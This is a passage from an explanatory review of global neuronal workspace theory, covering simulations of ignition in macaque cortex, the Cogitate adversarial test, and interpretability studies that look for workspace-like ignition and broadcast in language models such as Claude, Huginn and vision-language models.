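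In 2017, Darinka Trübutschek, Dehaene and colleagues looked for such a memory in people. They flashed a faint, masked target at one of 20 positions around a circle, and several seconds later participants reported where it had been and how well they had seen it. Even when participants said they had seen nothing, they chose the right position or one close to it more often than expected by chance. If they had seen the target, but not otherwise, brain rhythms in the alpha and beta bands stayed weaker during the delay, a sign of sustained processing. The researchers reproduced the long-lasting memory in a simulation with synapses like those in Mongillo's model.

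The memory seems to last longer than other evidence suggests. In *Strongly masked content retained in memory made accessible through repetition*, information about masked letters declined gradually, became hard to use after about 300 milliseconds and was almost gone by 700. The tasks differ, and a position may be easier to retain than a letter's identity. People in the 2017 experiment may instead have guessed a position early and then consciously remembered the guess, though the missing sign of sustained processing counts against this.

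Researchers disagree about whether the brain can use a silent trace without first turning it back into firing. In a 2019 study, Trübutschek, Dehaene and others asked people to report a position rotated by a set amount from the target's. Participants did better than chance even for targets they had not seen, but when they had to perform the rotation, alpha and beta rhythms weakened and the remembered position became decodable again. The researchers concluded that silent traces store information passively and that the brain must reactivate them to manipulate that information.

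Simpler tasks may not need this step. If someone only has to say whether a second stimulus matches the first, the strengthened connections will change the response to the second stimulus, and that change could be enough for a decision. Researchers also dispute how silent the traces are, because recordings made outside the skull can miss weak or occasional firing. Settling the matter would require recording many single neurons during the delay, in one task that requires only a comparison and another that requires people to transform what they remember.

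## The 2025 model of the macaque cortex

The simulations described so far use short chains of areas, with connections that the modellers chose. Real cortex has dozens of areas whose connections differ enormously in strength, so a signal could die out before reaching the frontal lobes, or set off activity everywhere. In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025), Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, including Sergent and Dehaene, simulated ignition in a network whose wiring comes from measurements in macaque monkeys.

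### Forty areas with measured connections

Anatomists measure these connections by injecting a tracer into one area. The nerve endings there take it up and carry it back to their cell bodies, so the number of labelled cells in each other area shows how much input that area sends. The largest counts are about 100,000 times the smallest. Klatzmann and colleagues raised the counts to the power of 0.3, which reduces that ratio to about 32, so that the weaker connections would still have some effect.

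The tracer also shows how feedforward a connection is, because feedforward connections start mostly in the upper layers of the cortex and feedback connections mostly in the deeper ones. The model treats every connection as a mixture of the two. The connection from V1, the primary visual cortex, to the next visual area, V2, is 72 per cent feedforward, while the one from LIP, an area in the parietal cortex, to V2 is 4 per cent feedforward.

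Each of the 40 areas contains two groups of excitatory neurons, which respond to different stimuli, and one group of inhibitory neurons. Groups that respond to the same stimulus excite one another across areas. The model tracks each group's average firing rate, not single spikes. Excitation is stronger in areas whose neurons have more dendritic spines, the small protrusions that receive most excitatory connections. Spine counts exist for 24 of the areas, and Klatzmann and colleagues estimated the rest from each area's place in the hierarchy. They left out conduction delays, the separate layers of the cortex and everything below the cortex, including the thalamus, which the 2003 and 2005 networks simulated.

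### Detecting a faint stimulus

In the simulated task, V1 receives a weak input for 50 milliseconds. Firing in V1 rises roughly in proportion to the input and returns to baseline soon after the input ends. In area 9/46d, part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, firing reaches a high level after about 200 milliseconds and stays there on some trials, but rises only briefly or not at all on others. Klatzmann and colleagues counted a trial as a hit if area 9/46d averaged more than 15 spikes a second over the last half second, and as a miss otherwise. V1 responds almost identically on hits and misses. Only random noise differs between the trials, whereas in the 2005 network the outcome depended on the phase of the neurons' own oscillations.

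The proportion of hits rose along an S-shaped curve as the input became stronger, as it does in monkeys and people. An input that the network detected on about 20 per cent of trials and one that it detected on about 80 per cent led to the same two levels of prefrontal firing. A stronger input made the high level more likely but did not raise the firing rate at that level.

The prefrontal jump is partly an assumption, because the modellers chose the parameters so that area 9/46d would have two stable levels of activity. They did not choose which other areas would join it. About 17 areas, mostly frontal and parietal, jumped between two levels, while the early sensory areas did not. The measured wiring produced something like the workspace that modellers had built into earlier models.

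To find out when the outcomes separate, Klatzmann and colleagues used a method that Sergent and colleagues had applied to people listening for faint vowels. At each moment, they compared three descriptions of the network's activity across trials. In the first, activity is unrelated to the input. In the second, all trials with the same input cluster around one average, which rises with input strength. In the third, each trial belongs to either a low or a high cluster, and input strength changes only the odds of belonging to each. The second description fitted best shortly after the stimulus, and the third fitted best from about 100 milliseconds. In the human recordings, the two clusters appeared at 250 to 300 milliseconds. Klatzmann and colleagues compare their timing with recordings from monkeys, whose prefrontal cortex starts to respond after about 60 milliseconds and peaks at 150 to 200.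 The simulation may also be too fast because it omits conduction delays.

Klatzmann and colleagues then trained decoders to tell hits from misses using activity in every area except 9/46d, which they had used to define the outcome. Decoders trained on the first 50 milliseconds soon stopped working, because the pattern of activity kept changing as the signal moved through the cortex. Decoders trained at any time between about 100 and 400 milliseconds worked throughout that period. Some early decoders later did worse than chance, because the pattern that had indicated a hit came to indicate a miss. They attribute this reversal to feedback from the ignited areas, which on balance inhibits the areas below them.

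This is a substantial change from the 2005 network, where feedback excited the lower areas and produced their second peak of firing. In the 2025 model, ignition amplifies the signal in the association areas (the frontal, parietal and temporal areas that combine information from several senses), but V1 gets no comparable late boost. Some recording studies have found sustained activity in early sensory areas during memory tasks, and others have found little or none. Klatzmann and colleagues suggest that such activity may be necessary only when a task depends on fine detail.

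### What decides a hit or a miss

To explain the two outcomes, Klatzmann and colleagues reduced the model to a single area with one excitatory and one inhibitory group. The excitatory group excites itself through NMDA receptors only. The state of this circuit depends mainly on s, the fraction of open NMDA channels, which follows

ds/dt = −s/τ + (1 − s)γr

where r is the firing rate of the excitatory group, τ is 60 milliseconds and γ, about 1.28, sets how many channels each spike opens. With no stimulus, the circuit can rest with s near 0 or stay active with s near 0.5. Between them, at about 0.2, lies an unstable state that works like the tipping point of the bistable unit.

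A stimulus temporarily removes the low state and the tipping point, leaving only the high state, and activity starts moving towards it. When the stimulus ends, the other two states reappear. If s has passed 0.2 by then, the circuit continues to the high state and the trial is a hit; otherwise, it returns to rest. Klatzmann and colleagues call this a dynamic bifurcation, where a bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's states. The bistable unit behaves the same way.

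Noise affects the outcome of a trial by changing how high s rises in the time available. Suppose, as a simplification, that the excitatory neurons fire at a constant rate during the 50 milliseconds and that s starts at zero. At 5 spikes a second, s reaches 0.19 and the trial is a miss, while at 6 it reaches 0.22 and the trial is a hit. Over 50 milliseconds, this difference is one extra spike for every 20 neurons. The outcome depends on s because firing rates in the model follow their input within about 2 milliseconds, while NMDA channels stay open long enough for the effect of the stimulus to outlast it.

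The 2005 runs left open whether an ignited state needs long-distance loops or only slow excitation. In the reduced circuit, an isolated area can hold its activity if its own excitatory connections are slow and strong enough. This does not prove that local loops sustain activity in the full network, because the reduced circuit has different connection strengths. Klatzmann and colleagues do not report a run that ignites all 40 areas and then cuts the connections between them.

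### Dividing the work between receptors

Tracing shows which areas are connected, but not which receptors a connection uses or whether it ends on excitatory or inhibitory neurons. Klatzmann and colleagues therefore ran the model with many combinations of these properties, and it behaved in one of three ways after a strong 50-millisecond stimulus. In some versions, activity died out everywhere. In others, the whole cortex stayed active, including V1. Only a limited range of combinations gave the realistic result, in which the association areas stayed active and the sensory areas did not. The version they used for most of their simulations had these values:

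| Connection | Share acting through NMDA receptors | Share reaching excitatory neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward part of a connection between areas | 0% | 100% |
| Feedback part of a connection between areas | 80% | 1.5% |
| Self-excitation within an area | 91% | 100% |

The model scales the input to excitatory and inhibitory neurons separately, so the 1.5 per cent figure overstates how inhibitory the feedback is. But feedback still supplies much less excitation than feedforward connections of the same measured strength, so the excitation that sustains activity must come largely from loops within each area and from connections between association areas, many of which are a fairly even mixture of feedforward and feedback.

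The feedforward path needs AMPA receptors because the signal has to travel through several areas before local inhibition stops it. With a constant, weak input, an AMPA connection reaches 99 per cent of its final strength within 10 milliseconds, while an NMDA connection reaches only 15 per cent. Inhibition takes time to build up because the inhibitory neurons have to fire first, so in the simulation fast excitation briefly outpaces it and reaches the prefrontal cortex. The modellers also searched for versions of the model that ignited within 130 to 200 milliseconds, the range that experiments suggest, and found nearly the same receptor settings.

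The next experiment changed only the local connections. When NMDA receptors carried 20 per cent of the local excitation, the frontal and parietal areas held their activity at an unrealistic 173 spikes a second. At 80 per cent they fired at 40 spikes a second. At 100 per cent they could no longer hold activity, which suggests that the network needs some fast excitation to start the slow kind. The equation for s probably explains the high firing rates. As firing rises from 40 to 173 spikes a second, the fraction of open NMDA channels grows only from 75 to 93 per cent, so a loop that relies on them gains little from firing faster. The fraction of open AMPA channels nearly triples, from 14 to 41 per cent, so a loop that relies on them keeps raising its own activity.

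These experiments separate amplification and holding better than the 2005 removals did. Fast feedforward excitation brings the signal up to the association areas, and slow local excitation keeps it there. The separation is still incomplete, because the local loops also raise firing to the ignited level. The earlier theory had assigned the slow, sustaining role to long-distance feedback. Klatzmann and colleagues still give feedback connections a larger NMDA share than feedforward connections, but AMPA receptors matter on both. They cut every connection between areas except the one from LIP to V2, which is a nearly pure feedback connection, and briefly stimulated LIP. The peak AMPA current in V2 was more than five times the peak NMDA current.

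Klatzmann and colleagues did not test competition between stimuli in their simulations. Each area has two excitatory groups that excite the same inhibitory neurons, so one group could suppress the other, but the stimulus reaches only the first group in every simulation. They leave the attentional blink and other cases of competition between stimuli to future work.

### Measuring the receptors

Anatomists can test the model's prediction that NMDA receptors make up a smaller share of all excitatory receptors in areas higher in the hierarchy. This is because lower areas receive much of the feedback, which acts largely through NMDA receptors, while higher areas receive more feedforward input through AMPA receptors. In the simulated cortex, the correlation between an area's rank and its NMDA share was −0.71. In the two unrealistic versions of the model, the share rose with rank instead.

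Klatzmann and colleagues checked this using autoradiography data from 109 regions of the macaque cortex. In autoradiography, researchers treat thin brain slices with radioactive molecules that bind to one kind of receptor, then measure the radioactivity on film. Neurons had more of both AMPA and NMDA receptors higher in the hierarchy, but AMPA rose faster, so the NMDA share fell, with a correlation of −0.81. This also removes an apparent conflict with research on working memory, which stresses NMDA receptors in the prefrontal cortex. Prefrontal neurons do have more NMDA receptors than V1 neurons, but AMPA receptors increase by a larger proportion.

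When the modellers adjusted the local connections in each area to match these measurements, the association areas still ignited and the sensory areas still did not. But the modellers did not change the receptor shares of the long-distance connections, and they allowed for a constant difference between the measured and simulated values.

The agreement is encouraging, but the prediction was not blind. Studies of human brains had already found that the NMDA share falls along the hierarchy, and some of the same researchers had published the macaque data in 2023. The slices also show only the total for each area. The mechanism depends on how receptors are divided among feedforward, feedback and local connections, and Klatzmann and colleagues know of no study that has measured this division.

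### Amplification without holding

A large network can carry a signal to the frontal lobes without holding it there. Joglekar and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a model of 29 macaque areas that also used measured connections. Lima, Shimoura and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Inter-areal Balanced Amplification Enhances Signal Propagation in a Large-Scale Circuit Model*, rebuilt the model and got qualitatively similar results. The model strengthens the excitation between areas and the inhibition within each area together, so the signal travels further up the hierarchy without destabilising the network. This is balanced amplification on the scale of the whole cortex. Changing the excitation and inhibition together can open or close the route to distant areas.

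Lima and colleagues' values for a single area show how brief the effect is. To imitate a short input, they started the excitatory neurons at 1 spike a second and the inhibitory neurons at 0. Solving their equations gives a peak of about 2 spikes a second with weak balanced amplification. With strong amplification, the rate peaks at about 5.5 after some 70 milliseconds and falls to 0.3 by 300 milliseconds. These times are approximate because Lima and colleagues had to estimate the time constant, which the 2018 paper did not state.

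In the 2018 model, the prefrontal cortex responds only when the input is strong enough, which looks like ignition. But Klatzmann and colleagues count the model among those that lack the late sustained activity seen in experiments, so a threshold alone is not enough. Balanced amplification has another drawback, according to *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation*, a study of marmosets. Signals weaken much less as they travel through the cortex, but areas no longer differ in how slowly they respond. In real cortex, higher areas respond more slowly, which would help them hold information.

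### When the activity should end

In the 2025 model, an ignited state lasts until the trial ends or until the modellers remove the vigilance signal, a weak excitatory current to the top three quarters of the hierarchy. The equations do not include spike-rate adaptation, the mechanism that ended ignition after 200 to 300 milliseconds in the 2005 network.

Human prefrontal activity is much briefer when people merely look at something. To test rival theories, Ferrante and colleagues (the Cogitate Consortium) used three methods to record brain activity from 256 people as they watched clearly visible pictures lasting 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Activity at electrodes in the visual areas distinguished faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy for about as long as the picture was shown. Activity at prefrontal electrodes did so with about 70 per cent accuracy, and for only 200 to 400 milliseconds.

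The difference may come from the task. Klatzmann and colleagues modelled an animal that must detect a faint stimulus and then report it, so it has a reason to keep the information. In *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a lecture on these results, Dehaene (2026) argues that ignition occurs whenever someone consciously perceives something but lasts longer only if the person needs to process it further. The vigilance signal could represent that need. In the simulation, though, the modellers switch the signal off by hand, so the model does not explain how a brain would end an ignition once the information was no longer useful.

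In the Cogitate test, the theory's proponents predicted a second ignition when the picture disappears, and this prediction failed. They had reasoned that ignition updates the contents of the workspace, and that the change from a picture to a blank screen requires an update. The 2025 model, like the 2005 network, does not produce this second ignition, because a circuit already in the high state stays there when the stimulus ends. The result therefore counts against the proponents' wider account of how experience continues over time, but not against the bistable mechanism.

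Insensitive methods are unlikely to explain the missing response. Of the 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, and 24 of those responded differently to different kinds of picture. The analysis also found the predicted pair of responses in ten electrodes in visual areas. A more exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode that responded both when the picture appeared and when the screen went blank, but about 150 milliseconds after each, earlier than predicted. Magnetic recordings showed some signs of the pattern in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, but these depended on the analysis settings and may have come from activity elsewhere. Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing response as the most serious challenge to the theory in their results, because people's experience plainly changed when the screen went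 blank.

Dehaene accepts that the prediction failed but denies that it was central to the theory. He points out that the protocol's prediction of an ignition applied only if the person consciously detected the picture's disappearance. In his view, viewers became briefly aware of each picture, then thought about something else and did not notice it disappear. He suggests making the disappearance matter, for instance by having an object pass behind a screen. He also argues that the sustained response in visual areas does not show that awareness continued, because these areas respond to pictures even under general anaesthesia.

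A separate defence, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, adds that the study used only clearly visible pictures and so could not compare conscious with unconscious processing, the theory's main subject. It puts the predicted window for ignition at 200 to 800 milliseconds after a picture appears, considerably wider than the preregistered 300 to 500.

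The condition about noticing was in the protocol, as Dehaene says, but the preregistration still treated a missing offset response as a challenge to the theory, because everyone involved assumed that people saw the pictures throughout. Without that assumption, the theory implies that someone looking straight at a face for a second and a half may be conscious of it for only a fraction of that time. To avoid explaining every missing ignition as a lapse of awareness, its defenders need a way to tell when people are aware without relying on prefrontal recordings.

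*Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* attempts this with a second task. People watched pictures like those in the Cogitate study and also responded to sounds, which came when a picture appeared or disappeared. If a picture occupies the workspace, the response to the sound should be late. Responses were reliably late when the picture appeared, even if the picture was irrelevant to the task and required no response. They were much less delayed when it disappeared, and the delay depended on how long the picture had lasted. A reanalysis of recordings from inside the skull showed that prefrontal activity varied in a similar way.

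This supports Dehaene's claim that pictures occupy the workspace only briefly, but it does not establish that people stop seeing them. A delayed response shows that some limited stage of processing is busy, and critics of the theory can reply that experience continues after that stage is free. Participants were barely aware of the delays, so asking them would not easily settle the matter.

The coming animal experiments no longer commit the theory to a response at stimulus offset. Gibbons and colleagues suggest looking for two groups of trials, one in which researchers can decode the stimulus from brain activity at offset and one in which they cannot. Finding both groups would fit the theory's claim that noticing is all or none. Finding only trials in which the stimulus cannot be decoded would not count against the theory unless the animals had a reason to watch for the offset.

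## Tests for ignition in language models

Ordinary language models were not designed to have a workspace, and they have no loop within a forward pass. Their layers might still process information abruptly, so that a representation is absent at one layer and fully formed a few layers later. Researchers have looked for this by measuring how suddenly information appears across the layers, and by finding the representations that a model can put into words and then changing them.

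### The Ignition Index

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, took the first approach. The procedure starts by damaging the input. Each content word is replaced by a blank with probability 1 − s, where the signal strength s runs in six steps from 0 (every content word blank) to 1 (text intact). As the model processes the damaged text, the procedure records the list of numbers for the last token at every layer. A probe, which is a simple classifier, is then trained at each layer to read a fact about the sentence from that list. Five of the seven tasks concern grammar, one the people and places a sentence names, and one the grammatical role of the verb's subject. Finally, an S-shaped curve is fitted to the probes' accuracy across the layers:

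accuracy(ℓ) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here ℓ is the layer, ℓ₀ is the midpoint of the rise, and y_min and y_max are the lowest and highest accuracy. The steepness β is the Ignition Index, capped at 300.

To check that the index reflects something in the text, Rahbar shuffled the probes' labels and repeated the fits. The average index fell from 113.1 to 11.8, and in six models it fell to zero. This shows that the index does not find steep curves regardless of the data, but not that the steep curves are ignition, because with shuffled labels accuracy stays near chance at every layer, so there is no rise to measure.

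Ordinary transformers, which Rahbar calls feedforward, averaged 130.0, while two Mamba models averaged 68.7. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary from token to token and has no attention. Rahbar's interpretation is that attention produces sharper transitions because, like broadcast, it makes information available everywhere at once.

The scores of individual models do not match these averages. The two Mamba models score 111.5 and 78.9, so no average of the two can be 68.7. Rahbar explains that the group figures pool all the individual fits, but pooling the same fits would give a number between the two scores. Averaging the listed models gives about 149 for the nine feedforward transformers and 95 for Mamba, a gap of 57 per cent instead of the reported 89. The smaller Mamba model also scores higher than two of the transformers.

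### The predictions that failed

Rahbar made four predictions in advance, and two of them failed outright. The index was predicted to rise with model size, but in the Pythia family it rose from 60.5 in the smallest model to 173.1 and 175.6 in the next two, then fell to 157.9 in the largest. The larger of two Gemma models also scored lower than the smaller one.

The index was also supposed to rise with signal strength, but several models scored highest when most or all of the content words were blank. Rahbar suggests that information from a badly damaged sentence either gets through at a single layer or fails completely. A simpler explanation is that the curve fits fail. By Rahbar's account, they hit the cap of 300 mainly when s is 0.2 or less, because accuracy then stays near chance and there is almost nothing to fit. An index that peaks when there is hardly any stimulus probably doesn't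 measure the kind of threshold seen in the 2005 brain simulation.

The results only weakly supported a third prediction, that the index would jump during training when a well-known type of circuit forms. In one Pythia model the jump came at step 256, well before the expected step of about 2,000, and a larger one had no detectable jump. The index may also be unreliable. The training analysis puts the larger model near zero from step 4,000 until the end of training, but the main comparison gives the finished model about 176. The training analysis used only 200 sentences per task, so the amount of data may be enough to move a model from one end of the scale to the other.

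### Depth is not stimulus strength

The formula is the one neuroscientists use for ignition, but with depth on the horizontal axis instead of stimulus strength. In the brain experiments, a steep curve means that a small change in the input produces a large change in the outcome. Here it means only that a probe can read a fact after a certain layer and not before it, which would also happen if that layer simply computed the fact.

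Transformers may show such jumps even without a threshold or a loop, because the probes read only the last token and information about earlier words can reach that position only through attention. When attention in one layer copies the relevant information there, the probes' accuracy should jump.

There is also a problem with units. Rahbar defines the width of a transition as the stretch over which accuracy climbs from 10 to 90 per cent of its range, which is ln 81/β, or about 4.39/β. The definition counts depth in layers, but the plots and the main results table use normalised depth, in which the whole stack has length 1. The two readings give very different widths:

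| Measurement | Index | Width if depth counts layers | Width in a 48-layer stack if depth is normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 113.1 | 0.04 layers | 1.9 layers |
| Shuffled labels | 11.8 | 0.37 layers | 17.9 layers |
| Feedforward transformers | 130.0 | 0.03 layers | 1.6 layers |
| State-space models | 68.7 | 0.06 layers | 3.1 layers |

If depth is measured in layers, the last two groups cannot be told apart. Accuracy is known only at whole layers, and a curve with β = 10 centred midway between two layers rises from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent of its range between them. A layer with intermediate accuracy would not help, because it fixes only the product of the steepness and the layer's distance from the midpoint. For example, if accuracy at a layer has risen through 73 per cent of its range, a β of 10 with the midpoint 0.1 layers earlier fits as well as a β of 100 with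 the midpoint 0.01 layers earlier.

If depth is normalised, the differences could be measurable in deep models, but the index then depends on the number of layers. The same one-layer transition would score about 53 in a 12-layer model and 211 in a 48-layer one. The widths listed for individual models do not establish whether depth was normalised. They may be percentages, since they range from 1.9 to 85.0, which is far too large for fractions of the stack, and the largest exceeds the 64 steps possible in that model.

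Rahbar shows that the gap between architectures remains after excluding the 23 per cent of fits that hit the cap, with average steepness of 77.2 and 36.4. So the cap did not create the gap, but both averages are still too steep to resolve if depth is measured in layers.

### Huginn

Huginn is a recurrent-depth model with 3.5 billion parameters that runs its repeated block 32 times by default, so it comes closer than the other models tested to having reverberation. Rahbar therefore predicted that it would have the highest index. Measured across layers, its index was 111.0, below the average for feedforward transformers. Rahbar then measured it across iterations of the block and got 234.8.

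The paper draws conflicting conclusions from this. Its introduction states that recurrent processing does not strengthen ignition beyond ordinary attention, but its discussion states that recurrence does strengthen ignition when ignition is measured along the right axis. It is also unclear how the two measurements differ. According to the appendix, the researcher recorded Huginn's activity once per iteration and treated the iterations as layers, so the measurement "across layers" must already have been largely across iterations.

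Coarser sampling could explain some of the higher score. Each iteration runs through several layers, so a rise that takes a few layers would look like a single jump between iterations. On one task, the index across iterations was 299.9, nearly at the cap. Huginn is the only model without a shuffled-label control, because the computing job ran out of time. This may be why the abstract lists 11 models and the main comparison includes 12.

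### What a threshold experiment would need

The 2005 simulation found a threshold and two clusters of outcomes. To test for these in a language model, one would vary the strength of the input and measure the response at each layer, to see whether it switches on abruptly in late layers but rises gradually in early ones. Rahbar already has accuracy at six strengths for every layer, so part of this test would only require plotting accuracy against strength for each layer. But accuracy is an average over many sentences, which can hide all-or-none outcomes just as averages over trials do in the attentional blink, so the test also needs the response to each sentence separately.

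A test for ignition in a language model needs a source of variation. A model does the same computation whenever it receives the same input, so repeating a borderline input would give the same result every time. An experimenter could add slight random noise to the input, or put the same weak word in many different sentences.

If Huginn's loop works like the bistable unit, the representations of borderline inputs should be similar after a few iterations and separate into two groups after many. Stopping the loop early would be equivalent to disabling feedback. To test whether the loop can hold a representation, one would have to remove the input partway through and see whether the representation survives further iterations. An ordinary transformer has no loop to disable, so the experiment could show a threshold there but could not trace it to reverberation.

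Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, propose a similar test for models that process images. They would show a picture at different contrasts and look for an abrupt switch in the representations the model can report, in contrast to a steady rise in earlier layers. They were responding to a study that gives a way to find those representations.

### The Jacobian lens

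Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied models made by their employer, Anthropic, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to know which internal representations a model is in a position to put into words. For each layer they computed how a small change in a token's list of numbers, h_ℓ, changes the final layer's lists for that token and all later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

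J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Such a table of sensitivities is called a Jacobian, which gives the Jacobian lens its name. Combining J_ℓ with the model's conversion from final-layer numbers to words gives every word in the vocabulary a direction in the layer's activity. Activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text.

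Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the part of the activity that a few of these directions can express. It never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activity. The lens gives meaningful words in a band of layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. After that, it mostly shows the next word the model will produce.

The researchers then changed the contents directly. Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" component for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the corresponding answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Most of the effect came from the J-space. In a separate set of 90 questions,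 swapping only the J-space part of a concept's representation changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder, which carries most of the variance, changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

The same swap can also affect several operations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions with different subjects, 76 of 192 swaps made the new answer the top-ranked one, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps between countries worked almost every time, but swaps between small numbers never worked at normal strength. These results are evidence for broadcast, which the detailed brain simulations mostly assume.

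Some processing did not depend on the J-space. On a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it kept writing fluent Spanish. This resembles the Stroop simulation, in which the processors could read a word without the workspace.

According to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

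### A blend of two countries

One experiment comes much closer to a threshold test than the Ignition Index does. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and completed them with a blend of two countries, made by mixing the numbers that represent their names at the input. A parameter α set the proportions, from all of country B at 0 to all of country A at 1. Using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, they measured how close the activity at each layer was to the activity each unmixed country produced.

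In early layers, activity changed almost in proportion to the blend of the two countries. From about layer 38 onwards (layers are numbered as percentages of depth), it was close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The range of α over which it switched shrank steeply between layers 21 and 42. At the most ambiguous blend, activity in early layers was about halfway between the two countries. By the middle of the model, the J-space part had split into two groups, while the rest was still often in between. The rest split later, though less cleanly.

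Dehaene and Naccache, who had written that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", added this result to their commentary as a sign of an all-or-none representation. The experiment varies the input, as the brain experiments do, but the total strength of the input stays about the same and one of the two countries always wins. It therefore tests competition between two contents more than whether a single weak content enters the workspace. Among the simple circuits, it resembles the pair of inhibiting units more than the single bistable unit. An experiment closer to presenting a faint flash would blend one country with a neutral filler and test whether the country suddenly appears at some strength.

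The split of outcomes into two groups also adds little evidence beyond the sharp switch. Each trial used a different sentence, and each sentence shifts the tipping point slightly, so a sharp switch alone will put most trials on one side or the other. In the 2005 simulation, the state of the neurons shifted the tipping point in much the same way.

The sharpening does not require a loop. If each of 20 layers enlarged the difference between the two countries by 20 per cent, the difference would grow about 38-fold unless something limited it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a feedforward network can reproduce as many steps of a recurrent network as it has layers. They did not remove whatever causes the switch, so the mechanism is unknown.

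### Which jobs the J-space does

The evidence on amplification comes from the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into it and measured the size of the output. In the middle layers, J-space directions produced an output about ten times as large as random directions did, which shows that later layers respond strongly to J-space content. However, the output may point in a different direction from the input, for instance from "spider" towards "eight". The self-exciting unit instead feeds a representation's activity back to the same representation, so the tenfold figure is better evidence for broadcast than for amplification.

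Language models hold information differently from the brain simulations. In one test, the model was instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits and then copied an unrelated sentence. "Orange" appeared in the J-space while it was copying the word "crookedly". But the instruction was still in the context, where attention could retrieve it for every new token. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the workspace doesn't have to maintain its contents because attention can retrieve them, and compare this to the silent memory traces that some neuroscientists propose.

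The researchers also switched off the 1 per cent of attention components in the middle layers that copy J-space content between tokens most strongly and faithfully. In a task where they planted a concept in the user's message and asked the model whether it had detected a thought, the rate of correct reports fell from 54 per cent to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen components had no such effect. On ordinary text, the model's most likely next word changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random components. These components therefore keep earlier content usable by carrying it between tokens, and the model can still write ordinary text largely without them.

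A language model can also hold information in the text it writes. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, the model did much worse on math word problems it had to answer directly. It did considerably better when it could write out the steps. The written steps presumably hold the intermediate results that would otherwise have to stay in the J-space.

The evidence on competition is mixed. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any time, and one or two in a single layer. When the list changed from one category to another, the old category disappeared within a few words. But related words could coexist, and almost an entire family of 80 was present after the first few had appeared. Those words probably represent one shared idea.

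Holding two things at once gave a similar result. When the model had to think about both citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, the two appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance (46 per cent against 53). When one was a calculation, such as 3² − 2, they appeared together only 9 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent by chance. Over the whole sentence, the calculated answer still reached the top of the lens on 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when the calculation was the only task. The concept and the calculation mostly occupied different tokens, so this looks more like taking turns than an attentional blink. No experiment removed the competition, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know what lets a representation into the J-space.

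### Models that see

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extend the lens to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In these models, an encoder processes patches of the image and a decoder combines the result with the question. Huang and Wang built a lens for each and expressed both in the same vocabulary, so they could compare word by word, for example, a patch showing a bicycle and the decoder's state just before the answer. A picture usually takes up far more tokens than a question and would dominate a plain average, so they gave image, text and formatting tokens equal weight in the decoder's lens. When reading an image, they also subtracted the average activity for other photographs, because that activity otherwise hid the object's name among uninformative words.

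The models' internal activity represented objects, colours and materials, but which of these the decoder could read depended on the question. Altering the activity associated with a concept could change the models' answers to questions that needed several steps of reasoning. The effect was generally larger when the researchers used a set of related words for the concept instead of just its name. They found these patterns in models of several families and sizes, although the models' internal organisation differed.

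In a vision-language model trained for the study, concepts became readable early in training, but the model could reliably select the one a question required only later. The brain simulations do not separate these two abilities so clearly, because the modellers set the connections by hand. The training result suggests that making information available and selecting from it are different abilities, at least in these models.

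The interventions again mainly provide evidence about broadcast, since they show that later processing uses the concepts. Selection by the question is a form of control, like the task bias that the 2003 simulation lacked, and it does not require one concept to suppress another. To show competition, an experiment would have to find that the presence of a rival makes a concept harder to read while the question stays the same. The same models are well suited to the contrast test that Dehaene and Naccache propose, because one lens could follow a fading image of a bicycle through the encoder while the other showed whether "bicycle" disappeared from the decoder gradually or all at once.

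## Language models built with a workspace

Researchers who look for a workspace inside an ordinary language model can't be sure that they have blocked every other path the information might take. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built a language model, AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), whose parts can exchange information only through a workspace. They could therefore cut the workspace, or replace a message in it, and know exactly which information they had changed. AFGW has 6.9 million parameters, about 1/500 as many as Huginn, and only answers questions about tiny invented worlds.

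### Four rounds for each token

Each world has four objects, four people and four places, described in sentences such as "The holder of football is Jeff" and "Jeff is in the room". AFGW's four modules correspond to the theory's processors. The binding reader can look up only the sentences about who holds what, and the location reader only those about where people are. The other two modules have no memory and only compete for the workspace. He and Wu fixed which module answers each type of question. The location reader answers "Where is the football?", although it cannot look up who holds the football.

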